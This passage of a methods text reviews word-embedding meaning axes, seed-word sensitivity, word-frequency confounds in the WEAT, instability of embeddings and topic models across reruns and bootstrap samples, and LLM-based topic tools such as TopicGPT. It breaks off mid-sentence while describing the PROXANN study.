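A list of a word's nearest neighbours mixes different kinds of relation. "Coffee" may be near "tea" because the two drinks are alike, and near "cup" because people use the words together. The mix depends on the size of the context window. Spirling and Rodriguez (2019), in *Word Embeddings*, note that very narrow windows tend to produce neighbours that are related grammatically, such as "dance" and "dancing", while wider ones tend to produce neighbours that share a subject, such as "Obama" and "President".

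An analyst who wants to know how rich or poor a word sounds needs something more specific. Kozlowski and colleagues build a meaning axis from pairs of opposites:

axis = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the vector of a word at one end, such as "rich", qᵢ is the vector of its opposite, and n is the number of pairs. They use several pairs so that the axis depends less on the quirks of any one word. The position of a word w on the axis, called its projection, is the cosine of the angle between the two:

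projection(w) = (w · axis) / (|w| × |axis|)

Here is an example in two dimensions, with invented vectors that all have a length of 1:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| rich | (0.8, 0.6) |
| poor | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| affluent | (1, 0) |
| destitute | (0, 1) |
| yacht | (0.96, 0.28) |
| bus | (0.28, 0.96) |

"Rich" minus "poor" is (1.4, −0.2), and "affluent" minus "destitute" is (1, −1). The axis is their average, (1.2, −0.6), which has length 1.34. The projection of "yacht" onto the axis is (0.96 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 0.6) / 1.34, or 0.73, well towards the rich end. "Bus" scores −0.18, slightly towards the poor end.

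Rotating the embedding does not change these scores, because they are cosines. Matsui and Ferrara also note that a single number can be compared between two embeddings even when their coordinates cannot. Stoltz and Taylor (2020), in *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings*, describe two ways to use this, with immigration as their example. An analyst can keep the words fixed and compare embeddings from different periods, or keep one embedding fixed and see where different documents fall in it.

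### Letting people choose between human and machine neighbours

Spirling and Rodriguez tested whether a model's nearest neighbours for a word are as good as the words people think of. They chose ten political prompts: "democracy", "freedom", "equality", "justice", "immigration", "abortion", "welfare", "taxes", "republican" and "democrat". They paid 100 crowdworkers to write down ten associations for each prompt, and used the ten most common answers as the human list. The machine list was the prompt's ten nearest neighbours in an embedding.

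A separate group, averaging 135 people for each comparison, saw a prompt with one word from each list and chose the one that better fitted the prompt's definition. Spirling and Rodriguez turned the choices into a score:

score = (probability that a judge picks the machine's word) / 0.5

A score of 1 means judges had no preference, and 0 means they always preferred the human word. If both lists supplied the same word, the researchers counted it as an even chance.

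They tested two GloVe embeddings. They trained one, the local embedding, on about 1.4 million speeches from the US Congress between 1991 and 2011, with 300 dimensions and a window of six words on each side. The other came pretrained on Wikipedia and news text. In the 2019 working paper, the local embedding averaged 69% of human performance and the pretrained one 86%, meaning that judges picked the local model's word about 35% of the time and the pretrained model's word about 43%. Scores varied a good deal between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.20 for the local model and 0.23 for the pretrained one.

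The paper gives the second figure as 86% in the results but 80% in the advice to practitioners. *Word Embeddings* (2022), the version published in the *Journal of Politics*, gives no percentage in its abstract but says that pretrained embeddings perform close to human coders or better. Based on the 2019 averages, "better" could apply to only some of the prompts.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants an embedding that reflects ordinary usage. It is less informative about the local model, because the judges were members of the public thinking about definitions, which favours vectors trained on general text. If members of Congress use "welfare" mostly when discussing particular bills, a faithful local model would list words that outsiders find odd. Crowdworkers had the same trouble with the property-listings topic in Hoyle and colleagues' study.

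The pretrained vectors also date from 2014. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) introduces vectors trained on newer text, which cover words that have since entered the language. Its evaluation does not repeat the comparison with human-generated neighbours, so the 86% figure applies only to the 2014 vectors.

#### Stability and the choice of settings

Fitting the same model again can change a word's neighbours, partly because training starts from random vectors. To measure this, Spirling and Rodriguez fitted the model ten times for each of 25 combinations of window size and number of dimensions. For each prompt, they ranked the vocabulary by closeness to it and calculated how strongly the rankings from different fits correlated.

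Wider windows generally gave more stable rankings. This pattern reversed at high numbers of dimensions for 100 randomly chosen words, but not for the ten political prompts. Models with very small windows and few dimensions did badly on most criteria. Increasing the window beyond 6 words and the number of dimensions beyond 300 improved fit only slightly. Judges who compared the neighbours from windows of 6 and 48 words did not clearly prefer either set.

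Their advice on repeated fitting is contradictory. They call the setting with six words and 300 dimensions stable enough to fit only once, then recommend fitting any model several times and averaging the distances. Repeated fitting is safer. A correlation across a vocabulary of 91,856 words mostly reflects words far from the prompt, while analysts usually print only the nearest ten, so two fits could agree closely on the whole ranking and still produce noticeably different lists. Analysts have to average distances rather than vectors because the vectors from separate fits lie in differently rotated spaces.

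#### Comparing groups of speakers

Spirling and Rodriguez also trained separate embeddings on Democratic and Republican speeches. For the political prompts, the pretrained embedding's rankings matched those from both parties' embeddings about equally well. This is some evidence that general vectors are not closer to one party's usage, but it does not mean that the parties use the words alike. A pretrained embedding has only one vector for "welfare", so on its own it cannot show whether the parties use the word differently.

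Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart's *Embedding Regression* (2023) presents a method that works with rare words and small collections, for which training a separate embedding for each group would be unreliable. The method combines pretrained vectors with a sample of passages in which a group uses a word, and produces a new vector for the word in those contexts. A regression then estimates how the vector varies with characteristics such as party.

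### Comparing axes with survey ratings

To test their axes, Kozlowski and colleagues surveyed 398 Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk in 2016 and 2017. The respondents rated 59 occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names from 0 to 100 on three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and white to African American. For example, a respondent might rate how working class or upper class a steak is.

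The researchers weighted the answers by race, education and sex to bring the sample closer to the US population, then averaged them for each item. They built the matching axes in three embeddings and correlated the average ratings with the projections:

| Training text and method | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 (word2vec) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News (word2vec) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
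| Web pages (GloVe) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender axis matched human ratings best, with a correlation of 0.90, which means it accounts for 81% of the variation in average ratings between items. The class axis accounts for about a third at most. Part of the gap may come from a mismatch in concepts, because the survey question was about working class and upper class while the axis used words for wealth and poverty, and a plumber, for example, can be both working class and well off.

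The fit was weakest for race in Google Books, where the axis accounts for about 7% of the variation. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Google Books includes many technical reports with little content about race. The software had also converted all text to lower case, which reduced the number of usable word pairs from seven to five. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so an axis between them picks up associations unrelated to people. Correlations range from 0.27 to 0.75, so a survey check on one embedding does not validate another, even when the seed words are similar.

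Kozlowski and colleagues consider the correlations conservative because errors in the survey would weaken them. But they also picked items likely to differ widely on the three scales, which would strengthen the correlations. It is easier to put "opera" and "rap" in the right order than two items that people rate almost the same. First names probably make the gender test easier too. The correlations could be lower for the words in an ordinary research project.

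#### A test on the 1950s

Researchers often apply meaning axes to past periods that they can no longer survey. Kozlowski and colleagues instead used a 1958 study in which 30 college students had rated 360 words on 20 scales such as "kind–cruel" and "rounded–angular". They compared the ratings for 349 of these words with the words' projections in an embedding trained on books from the 1950s.

The correlation was positive and statistically significant on all 20 scales, and above 0.60 on six, including "good–bad" and "beautiful–ugly". It tended to be lower on scales where the students had put most words near the middle. Thirty students are a narrow sample of 1950s America, but the result is good evidence that an axis can recover past judgments on far more subjects than class, gender and race.

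The surveys support their main historical findings less directly. They compared the wealth axis with other axes, decade by decade, and found that education became much more closely aligned with wealth over the twentieth century. This finding depends on the angle between two axes, but the surveys tested only where words fall on an axis. Errors that hardly affect the order of the words could still affect the angle, for example if the seed words used to define the two axes are similar.

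To score a speech or article, the analyst also has to combine the values of many words. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Toolkit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, warn that document scores from weighted word lists are often strongly associated with document length. This can happen even when the values of single words correlate highly with human judgments.

### Finding the texts behind a score

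Suppose the projection of "perfume" on the wealth axis indicates that the word was associated with the rich in the 1900s, but a reviewer doubts it. As with any other cosine, she cannot trace this projection to particular documents. It depends on every context in which "perfume", "rich", "poor" and the other seed words appear.

In Kozlowski and colleagues' case, the documents are not available. The Google Books data consist of five-word phrases that occur more than 40 times in the whole collection, with a count for each year. A reviewer could find phrases that include "perfume", but not the novels or advertisements they came from. Pretrained embeddings can be even harder to trace. *A New Pair of GloVes* acknowledges that the original developers of the 2014 vectors did not carefully document which versions of the data they used or how they prepared them.

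Analysts can measure how much a score depends on particular texts without identifying them. Kozlowski and colleagues split their collection into 20 parts, trained an embedding on each, and calculated a 90% confidence interval from the variation between the results. A word that occurs rarely and in very different contexts gets a wide interval. This would show the reviewer that the score for "perfume" depended heavily on particular texts, but not which phrases were responsible.

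Another approach is to alter the training texts and see how the score changes. Brunet and colleagues did this in 2019 for measures of bias and found larger effects for rarer words. Words linked to the seeds only through other words could also strongly influence the score. A search for passages that contain the seed words may therefore miss some of the texts that affect it.

Embedding regression makes tracing easier because it builds a group's vector for "welfare" from a known set of passages, which a reader can read. But the pretrained vectors for the surrounding words are still just as hard to trace.

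### How much depends on the seed words

In the invented example, the two pairs of seed words give quite different answers when used separately:

| Seed pairs | Projection of "yacht" | Projection of "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| rich–poor | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| affluent–destitute | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| both | 0.73 | −0.18 |

"Bus" is on the rich side of one axis and the poor side of the other, although both word pairs seem to be about money. "Yacht" scores higher than "bus" on all three, so the order of the words is more robust here than the sign of their scores.

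In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined the seed words that researchers use to measure bias in text. They collected 178 sets from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. Some sets contained the associations that researchers wanted to measure. One list of words for domestic work included "mom", so any text that mentions mothers would seem to connect women with housework. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

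To test whether the choice of word set changes conclusions, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec embeddings on two collections of book reviews, one for romance and one for history and biography. They compared how negatively reviewers in each genre portray women by measuring how close each of six published sets of words for women was to a set of unpleasant words. The results for romance were similar whichever set they used, but those for history and biography varied widely. With some sets the genres looked the same, and with others they differed greatly. Results also varied between sets in the pretrained Google News embedding.

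One of the six sets lists occupations, such as "nanny" and "librarians". Few researchers would choose it to represent women in general, so including it exaggerates the range somewhat. But another set begins with "lady", "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and a researcher could accept it without much thought.

Antoniak and Mimno also report that shuffling word pairs can change how strongly the differences between paired words share a common direction. They tested this using principal component analysis on an embedding of *New York Times* articles. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" had one dominant direction, which disappeared when they matched the same words at random. For social class words from Kozlowski and colleagues, shuffling instead produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the original pairs.

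This problem does not affect an axis made by simple averaging. The average of the differences equals the average of the words at one end minus the average of those at the other, so changing the pairs does not change the axis. Kozlowski and colleagues likewise found that pairing had minimal effect on how well their axes predicted the survey ratings. They also found little difference between axes built from 10 pairs and from 40, although fewer pairs may be less reliable.

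Kozlowski and colleagues drew their seeds from five thesauruses, two of them historical, and listed all the seeds in an appendix so that other researchers can repeat the analysis with different words. Antoniak and Mimno also ask researchers to publish their seeds, define the concept in writing, and compare the seeds with alternatives. If an analyst reports results from only one set, readers cannot tell whether another reasonable set would have reversed them.

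### When a score reflects how common a word is

Embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, and positive words are more common than negative ones. A rare name may therefore end up near negative words even if nobody writes anything bad about people with that name.

Austin van Loon, Salvatore Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested whether this affects a popular measure of prejudice, the word embedding association test (WEAT). For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, its basic quantity is

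s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The WEAT compares these values for two groups of names and is closely related to a meaning axis. If all the vectors have a length of 1, s(w) equals the projection of w on an axis from B to A, multiplied by the length of the axis. In the invented example, s("yacht") is 0.98, which is 0.73 × 1.34. If word frequency biases one measure, researchers therefore have reason to check the other for the same bias.

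The researchers used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, posted between 2010 and 2014. They trained a word2vec model on an equal sample from every area, then continued the training separately with 500,000 tweets from each. A higher WEAT score meant that Black names were closer to unpleasant words, relative to white names. They compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation in the same areas. The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no association:

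| Outcome | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias, from a reaction-time test | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias, from self-reports | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the associations in the first two columns are statistically significant. The standard controls included poverty, education, population and region, so a reviewer might well have accepted the measure on these results. But when van Loon and colleagues instead controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white names, none of the associations remained significant. People mention Black names less often in areas where fewer Black Americans live, and the WEAT score largely reflected that difference in frequency.

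They conclude that name frequency explains all of the associations. The results don't fully support this for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either set of controls and only its statistical significance changes. The explanation is much more convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.22 to 0.06.

The study covers one type of word2vec model and one test, so it does not show that all axes have this fault. Words for sports or foods may differ less systematically in frequency from one region to another. The risk is greatest when analysts compare groups of very different sizes, as studies of prejudice often do. As a simple precaution, analysts can correlate the projections with word frequency and control for frequency in any regression.

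### Which measure of similarity to use

Both neighbours and projections normally depend on cosine similarity. A common alternative is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, which can give different nearest neighbours. For example, the vector (2, 1) is closer to (4, 2) than to (1, 2) by cosine similarity, but closer to (1, 2) by Euclidean distance (1.41 compared with 2.24).

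Matsui and Ferrara checked how much this matters in practice, using 1.5 million random word pairs from the pretrained Google News embedding. The correlation between the two measures was 0.357, but it rose to 0.991 after they scaled every vector to length 1.

They argue that the measures are not interchangeable even after scaling, but for nearest neighbours they are. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance, and both measures rank words in the same order. The correlation is below 1 only because the relationship is curved. Nearly all the disagreement in the first comparison therefore comes from the lengths of the vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their vectors before they build an axis.

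Even with scaling, cosine is an imperfect measure of similarity. Matsui and Ferrara cite a 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that cosine can underestimate how similar people consider two words to be, and traced this to word frequency. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths raise a more basic objection, that human similarity judgments break rules any distance must obey. For example, distance must be the same in both directions, but people may find a copy more like the original than the original is like the copy. Their paper shows that word2vec and GloVe fail to capture some features of human judgments.

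### Treating an axis as a hypothesis

Defenders of axes can reply that other people can test an axis even if they cannot trace it to particular texts. As with Lauretig's anchor words, the analyst chooses the concept before seeing any results, which is why Stoltz and colleagues call the approach deductive. If an axis measures wealth, "banker" should score higher than "nanny", and the data can disprove this.

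In a 2018 study that Matsui and Ferrara describe, Garg and colleagues used embeddings trained on a century of text to measure how close the names of occupations were to words for men and words for women. The results correlated with the shares of men and women in those occupations. Employment figures do not depend on anyone's choice of seed words, so the correlation is stronger evidence than a plausible list of neighbours.

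The Twitter study shows how such a test can mislead. The WEAT scores correlated with implicit bias measured in a separate experiment, and the correlation held after the usual controls, but the likely cause was the frequency of names. A warning sign was that areas with higher WEAT scores had less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action, the opposite of what a measure of prejudice should show. Researchers who write down in advance the direction they expect for every association are less likely to explain away such a result.

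A useful test must also be able to change what the researchers do. When the race axis correlated at only 0.27 with the survey ratings, Kozlowski and colleagues left race out of their historical analysis. They could still have computed a race score for every word in every decade, but the scores alone would not have shown that they were unreliable.

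## What changes when a model is fitted again

Another researcher can check a published topic or list of neighbours by fitting the same kind of model to the same documents. The new topics and neighbours may differ from the originals and be just as readable. Reading the original output more carefully would not reveal this, because even a label that matches the documents perfectly in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

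### Topic models that settle on different solutions

The software that fits a topic model starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. It can therefore get stuck at a local solution, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a very different solution would fit better.

Here is an invented collection of four speeches, with ten words each:

| Speech | college | hospital | funding | regulation |
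|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

A model with two topics can divide the speeches by institution or by type of policy. Either way, each speech belongs entirely to one topic:

| Solution | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Average log probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| By institution | college 0.6, funding 0.2, regulation 0.2 | hospital 0.6, funding 0.2, regulation 0.2 | −0.95 |
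| By policy | funding 0.4, college 0.3, hospital 0.3 | regulation 0.4, college 0.3, hospital 0.3 | −1.09 |

The division by institution fits better, since its average is closer to zero. But once the software has reached the division by policy, no small change improves the fit. If it moves a little of speech 1 from the funding topic to the regulation topic, "college" becomes no more likely, because it has a probability of 0.3 in both topics, and "funding" becomes less likely. To reach the better solution, the software would have to swap all of speech 2 with all of speech 3. Gibbs sampling sometimes accepts a change that lowers the fit, but it moves one word at a time, so with long documents it may not reach the better solution in a reasonable time.

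If one party gave speeches 1 and 2 and the other gave speeches 3 and 4, the division by institution would show two parties with no topics in common. The division by policy would show no difference between them, because each party would have one speech in each topic. Both sets of topics are easy to label, and every speech fits its label.

The usual advice is to run the model from many starting points and keep the run that fits best. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, use topic models as their main case of this problem. The best of 20 runs may not be the best possible, and a better fit does not guarantee more useful topics. For a research question about spending versus rules, the division by policy would be the one to use, despite its worse fit. Some programs compute their starting guess from the data instead of drawing it at random. They give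 the same answer every time, but that answer can still be a local solution.

#### The number of topics

With four topics instead of two, each speech in the example could have its own topic, such as "college funding" or "hospital regulation". The fit would improve again, to −0.67 per word, but no single topic would cover colleges. An analyst measuring attention to colleges would have to add two topics together, and in a real collection she would have to decide which of dozens to add.

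Researchers often try several numbers of topics and use a validation method to choose among them. The validation method can itself affect which model they choose. *Validation in unsupervised Computational Text Analysis Methods* (Bernhard-Harrer, 2024), a University of Vienna dissertation, reports a study that applied LDA and Top2Vec to the same documents. The models' relative performance differed significantly depending on the validation method, so two researchers using different recognised methods could each justify choosing a different model.

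Some findings are less affected by such changes than others. Goel and colleagues' main result held at every number of topics they tried. They could compare the results without matching topics across models, because their score summarises how well donors predict all the topic shares together. The link between career colleges and the topic labelled "Education (higher ed)" depends more on the number of topics, since a model with 30 topics might have only a general education topic.

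#### Cleaning the text

Before fitting a model, the analyst decides whether to remove punctuation, numbers, common words and rare words, convert capitals to lower case, include pairs of adjacent words, and reduce words to their stems. These seven yes-or-no decisions alone give 2⁷, or 128, versions of the same collection. Some have odd side effects. For example, a widely used stemming program turns both "university" and "universe" into "univers", so a speech about astronomy would look slightly more like one about higher education.

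Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that decisions about preprocessing have "profound effects" on the results of real models. They argue that theory is usually too vague to settle those decisions. A theory about why legislators discuss education, for example, is unlikely to specify how rare a word must be before the analyst drops it.

Denny and Spirling also doubt that researchers can borrow rules for cleaning text from supervised learning, in which a model learns from documents that people have already labelled. In supervised learning, an analyst can try several ways of cleaning the text and keep the one that gets the most labels right, but a topic model has no correct labels to score against. Denny and Spirling offer software that estimates how sensitive the results from a particular collection are to the way its text is cleaned. If the sensitivity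 is high, a result from only one version of the text is weak evidence.

### Embeddings trained again on the same documents

Word2vec starts from random vectors and draws random noise words during training, so two runs on the same text produce different embeddings. They differ by more than a rotation, which would preserve the distances between words, so a word's neighbours can change.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured stability as the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. In one example, they trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times* and looked up "international". The three pairs of runs shared four, three and five neighbours, an average stability of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists. One run also had "folk"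 and "philadelphia", another had "whitney" and "chicago", and the third had "jazz" and "glimmerglass" (an opera festival).

That collection had only about 28,000 sentences, and "international" occurred just 106 times. To find out what affects stability more generally, Wendlandt and colleagues used five sections of the *New York Times*, all five combined, and the much larger English records of the European Parliament. They followed 2,521 words found in all of these collections. They trained embeddings of five sizes, from 50 to 800 dimensions, with word2vec, GloVe and PPMI, an older method that compresses a table of how strongly words are associated. They then used regression to estimate how stability depended on the word, the text and the method.

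Among embeddings trained on the same kind of text, GloVe was the most stable, PPMI was close behind, and word2vec was considerably less stable. Word frequency explained little of the difference in stability between words. In a separate test on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text, rare words were unstable and very common words were stable, but words of medium frequency varied widely in stability. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a word is stable because it occurs a few hundred times.

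Wendlandt and colleagues also report average stability by part of speech, from 22% for punctuation marks to 47% for numerals, with nouns at 30%. These averages appear to include pairs of embeddings trained on different texts or with different methods, so they probably understate how similar two runs on the same text would be.

Unstable neighbours matter less when the embedding is only an input to another model. In one experiment, a neural network used word2vec vectors to label words by part of speech. It was right 95.5% of the time when it could adjust the vectors during training, compared with 85.0% when they were fixed. It generally made larger adjustments to the vectors of less stable words. A social scientist who reads a list of neighbours has no such step to correct it.

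### Changing the documents slightly

Any collection is itself a sample. A court database may lack some opinions, and a researcher who downloads forum posts a month later may find that users have deleted some. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, separated this source of variation from the randomness of the software. They trained embeddings in three ways:

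- Fixed: the same documents in the same order each time, so that only the software's randomness can change the result.
- Shuffled: the same documents in a new order each time.
- Bootstrap: a new set of documents each time, drawn at random from the collection. A document can appear twice or not at all.

They used six collections of the kind social scientists study: sports and music articles from the *New York Times* in 2000, posts from the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, and opinions from two US federal appeals courts, the 4th and 9th Circuits. For each collection and each way of arranging it, they trained 50 embeddings with each of four methods: word2vec, GloVe, PPMI and latent semantic analysis. They then tracked the cosine similarities between 20 query words and the rest of the vocabulary.

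Shuffling the documents added little to the existing variation, but resampling them increased it for all four methods, least of all for PPMI. Wendlandt and colleagues' figures also suggest that training order has little effect, although they call it important. Leaving out the position at which words first appear lowered the share of variation their regression explained only from 30.1% to 29.1%.

The changes were large enough to alter what a reader would conclude. These are the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in three of the bootstrap runs of word2vec on opinions from the 9th Circuit:

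| Run | Nearest neighbours, closest first |
|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus, gestation, surgery, expiration, sudden, fetal |
| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival, pain, headaches, birthday, neck, tenure |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin, throat, grandmother, daughter, panic, jaw |

Antoniak and Mimno point out that run 1 suggests judges associate pregnancy with abortion and viability, while run 5 suggests they associate it with prisons and family visits. Run 7 seems to be about relatives and injuries. A legal scholar could write a convincing interpretation of any of these results.

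Antoniak and Mimno compared lists using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that two lists share divided by the number of different words in both together. Runs 1 and 5 share only "surgery" out of 19 different words, so their coefficient is 0.05. Runs 1 and 7 share nothing and score 0. (Four shared words out of ten, the average for "international", would be a coefficient of 4/16, or 0.25, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.)

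When Antoniak and Mimno trained GloVe on AskScience posts, "selection" was the nearest neighbour of "evolution" in all seven runs they print. But "human" and "humans" ranked near the top in one run and were missing from the top ten in another, which would matter to someone studying whether people connect evolution with their own species.

Document length may explain part of the contrast between the two examples. The court collection has more words, roughly 20 million compared with 15 million, but they come from fewer than 10,000 long opinions instead of more than 330,000 short posts. Some words, such as a defendant's name, occur many times in one opinion and hardly anywhere else, so their positions can change completely depending on whether that opinion is in the sample. Antoniak and Mimno found that variation fell when they resampled single sentences instead of whole documents, and rose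 when they used only a fifth of a collection.

The "pregnancy" lists vary more than they would if a colleague reran the analysis on exactly the same files, because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the documents on average, a much bigger change than a new random start. The lists show whether a similar set of opinions from the same court would have led to the same conclusion. The conclusion has to hold across such sets if a study makes claims about judges and not just about one set of files.

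Bernhard-Harrer found in another study from her dissertation that different validation methods favoured different embedding settings, and that those settings led to different interpretations in a practical example.

### Matching topics and averaging similarities

An analyst can fit either kind of model many times and report what stays the same. This is easier with embeddings, even though topics are easier to read.

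The cosine between "pregnancy" and "abortion" compares the same two words in every run, so an analyst can average it directly. Antoniak and Mimno recommend doing this over bootstrap samples and reporting the spread as well as the average. In a talk on the same work, they say that about 20 samples are enough. If "abortion" is closer to "pregnancy" than "visit" is in 19 of 20 samples, the analyst can report that ranking with some confidence. If the ranking holds in only 11, she should not report it, even if it seems plausible.

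Averaging over more random starts on the same documents makes the average more precise, because the software's randomness cancels out. Drawing more bootstrap samples gives a better estimate of the uncertainty that comes from having a limited collection, but doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Dividing the spread across bootstrap samples by the square root of the number of samples, as one would for the error of an ordinary average, would therefore make the result look far more certain than it is.

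Topic 7 in one run may be topic 31 in another, so the analyst has to match topics across runs before she can compare them. One way is to score every pair of topics, one from each run, by taking the smaller of each word's two probabilities and adding these up over all words. Identical topics score 1, and topics with no words in common score 0. She then pairs the topics with the highest scores.

Matching topics across runs works if most of them reappear with small changes. It fails in the example with four speeches because every pair of topics across the two solutions has the same overlap, 0.5. The college topic and the funding topic, for instance, share 0.3 for "college" and 0.2 for "funding". No topic in one run therefore has a counterpart in the other, and averaging topics across the runs would produce a mixture found in neither.

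A person may still need to judge the less obvious matches, for example when one topic splits into two. Chuang, Roberts and colleagues present an interactive tool in *TopicCheck* for aligning topics from different runs to assess their stability. They note that discussions of content analysis, traditionally done by coding texts by hand, centre on whether others can reproduce the results. Applying that standard to a topic model would mean reporting how often each topic reappeared, alongside its words and label. An education topic that appears in 48 of 50 runs deserves more trust than one that appears in 9, although their word lists might look equally good.

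### Models that never change

A researcher can avoid most of this by using a pretrained embedding. Anyone with the same file will get the same neighbours for "pregnancy", whatever the size of their own collection. Researchers who use topic models can similarly publish the fitted word probabilities, so that others can calculate topic shares for new documents without fitting the topics again.

Repeating an analysis exactly can reveal mistakes in code, but it cannot show that the result is sound. A pretrained embedding comes from one set of texts and, if it is a word2vec or GloVe model, from one random start. Training it again might have produced different neighbours. Everyone who uses the file relies on the same training run, so ten studies that find the same odd association in those vectors do not confirm it independently.

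Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, has the same weakness. The PPMI software that Antoniak and Mimno used randomly skips some occurrences of common words, but it came with a fixed seed, so a user who ran it twice would have seen no variation from these random choices. When Antoniak and Mimno removed the fixed seed, PPMI gave the most variable cosines of the four methods. Wendlandt and colleagues, by contrast, described PPMI as having no random component and trained it only once for each setting. Whether PPMI looks stable therefore depends partly on how the software handles common words and whether its seed is fixed.

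Using a pretrained model also changes the research question, because its nearest neighbours for "pregnancy" reflect the texts it was trained on rather than the opinions of the 9th Circuit. To study those judges, a researcher has to use text from their opinions, and the result will again depend on which opinions she has.

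## User studies comparing word-count topics, embedding clusters and topics written by language models

Newer alternatives to LDA build topics from embeddings or have a language model write them. Like LDA, they produce a set of topics and a record of which documents belong to each. Their developers mostly compared them with LDA using automatic scores. Two studies from 2025 instead had people use topics as researchers do, by naming them, applying the names to new documents, and using them to answer questions about a collection.

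### How the newer tools build topics

BERTopic treats topic modelling as clustering. As Grootendorst explains in *BERTopic* (2022), a language model first embeds every document. A second program compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions, because in a space with hundreds of them the nearest document is hardly closer than the farthest. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of documents and sets aside any that belong to no group. Only after this does the software choose topic words, by giving each word t in a cluster c a weight:

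weight(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

tf(t, c) is the number of times word t occurs in the documents of cluster c, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words in a cluster. Suppose "students" and "people" each occur 300 times in one cluster of speeches, and clusters average 20,000 words. If "students" occurs 400 times overall, its weight is 300 × log 51, or about 1,180. If "people" occurs 6,000 times overall, its weight is about 440.

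Speeches can therefore be in the same cluster without sharing any content words. The topic words describe a cluster but do not determine which documents belong to it. With LDA, an analyst could trace the invented speech's 14% share of health care to the word "nurses". *Does Syntax Matter?* (Meneghini, 2026) points out that researchers cannot easily explain why an embedding-based model put two documents in the same cluster. Each document also belongs to a single cluster, which suits a short post better than a speech on several subjects.

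The contextualized topic model, or CTM (not the correlated topic model, which has the same initials), stays closer to LDA. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adding each document's embedding to its word counts. One neural network turns this combined input into topic shares, and a second tries to reconstruct the word counts from those shares. Like LDA, the model produces a word list for each topic and a share of every topic for each document.

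*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the topics. It gave GPT-4 two example topics and then about 1,000 documents, one at a time. For each document, the model either chose an existing topic or added a new one, written as a label with a one-sentence description, such as "Trade: Mentions the exchange of capital, goods, and services". The software then found pairs of topics with similar embeddings, had the model merge near-duplicates, and dropped rare topics. Finally, the cheaper GPT-3.5 assigned topics to the other documents and quoted a passage to support each assignment.

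The quotations make it much easier to trace a result back to the texts, but they support only the assignments that the model made. To find education speeches that the model missed, an analyst still has to read speeches it assigned to other topics.

In LLooM, which Lam and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model picks out key sentences from the texts, a clustering program groups them, and the model writes a topic for each group. Each topic comes with a question, such as "Does this text relate to efforts in environmental protection or conservation?"

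| Tool | What a topic looks like | What a document gets |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | A list of words | A share of every topic |
| CTM | A list of words | A share of every topic |
| BERTopic | A list of words | One cluster, or none |
| TopicGPT | A label and a description | One or more topics, each with a quotation |
| LLooM | A label and a question | The topics whose question it fits |

In 2023, Pham and colleagues compared TopicGPT's assignments with categories that people had given to Wikipedia articles and to summaries of bills in the US Congress. Their main score was the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, which is high when most documents in a topic share a category and most documents in a category share a topic. On Wikipedia, TopicGPT scored 0.74, LDA 0.64 and BERTopic 0.58. On the bills, TopicGPT scored 0.57, LDA 0.52 and BERTopic 0.39. People also compared the topics with the official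 categories and found that 30.3% of TopicGPT's Wikipedia topics did not align with them, compared with 62.4% of LDA's.

### Naming a topic and applying the name

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, take Goel and colleagues' study of donations as their starting point. They designed a test of whether people who have named a topic would put the same documents in it as the model does. (Hoyle also led the 2021 study of coherence scores and is an author of TopicGPT.) Each judge worked on one topic, in three steps:

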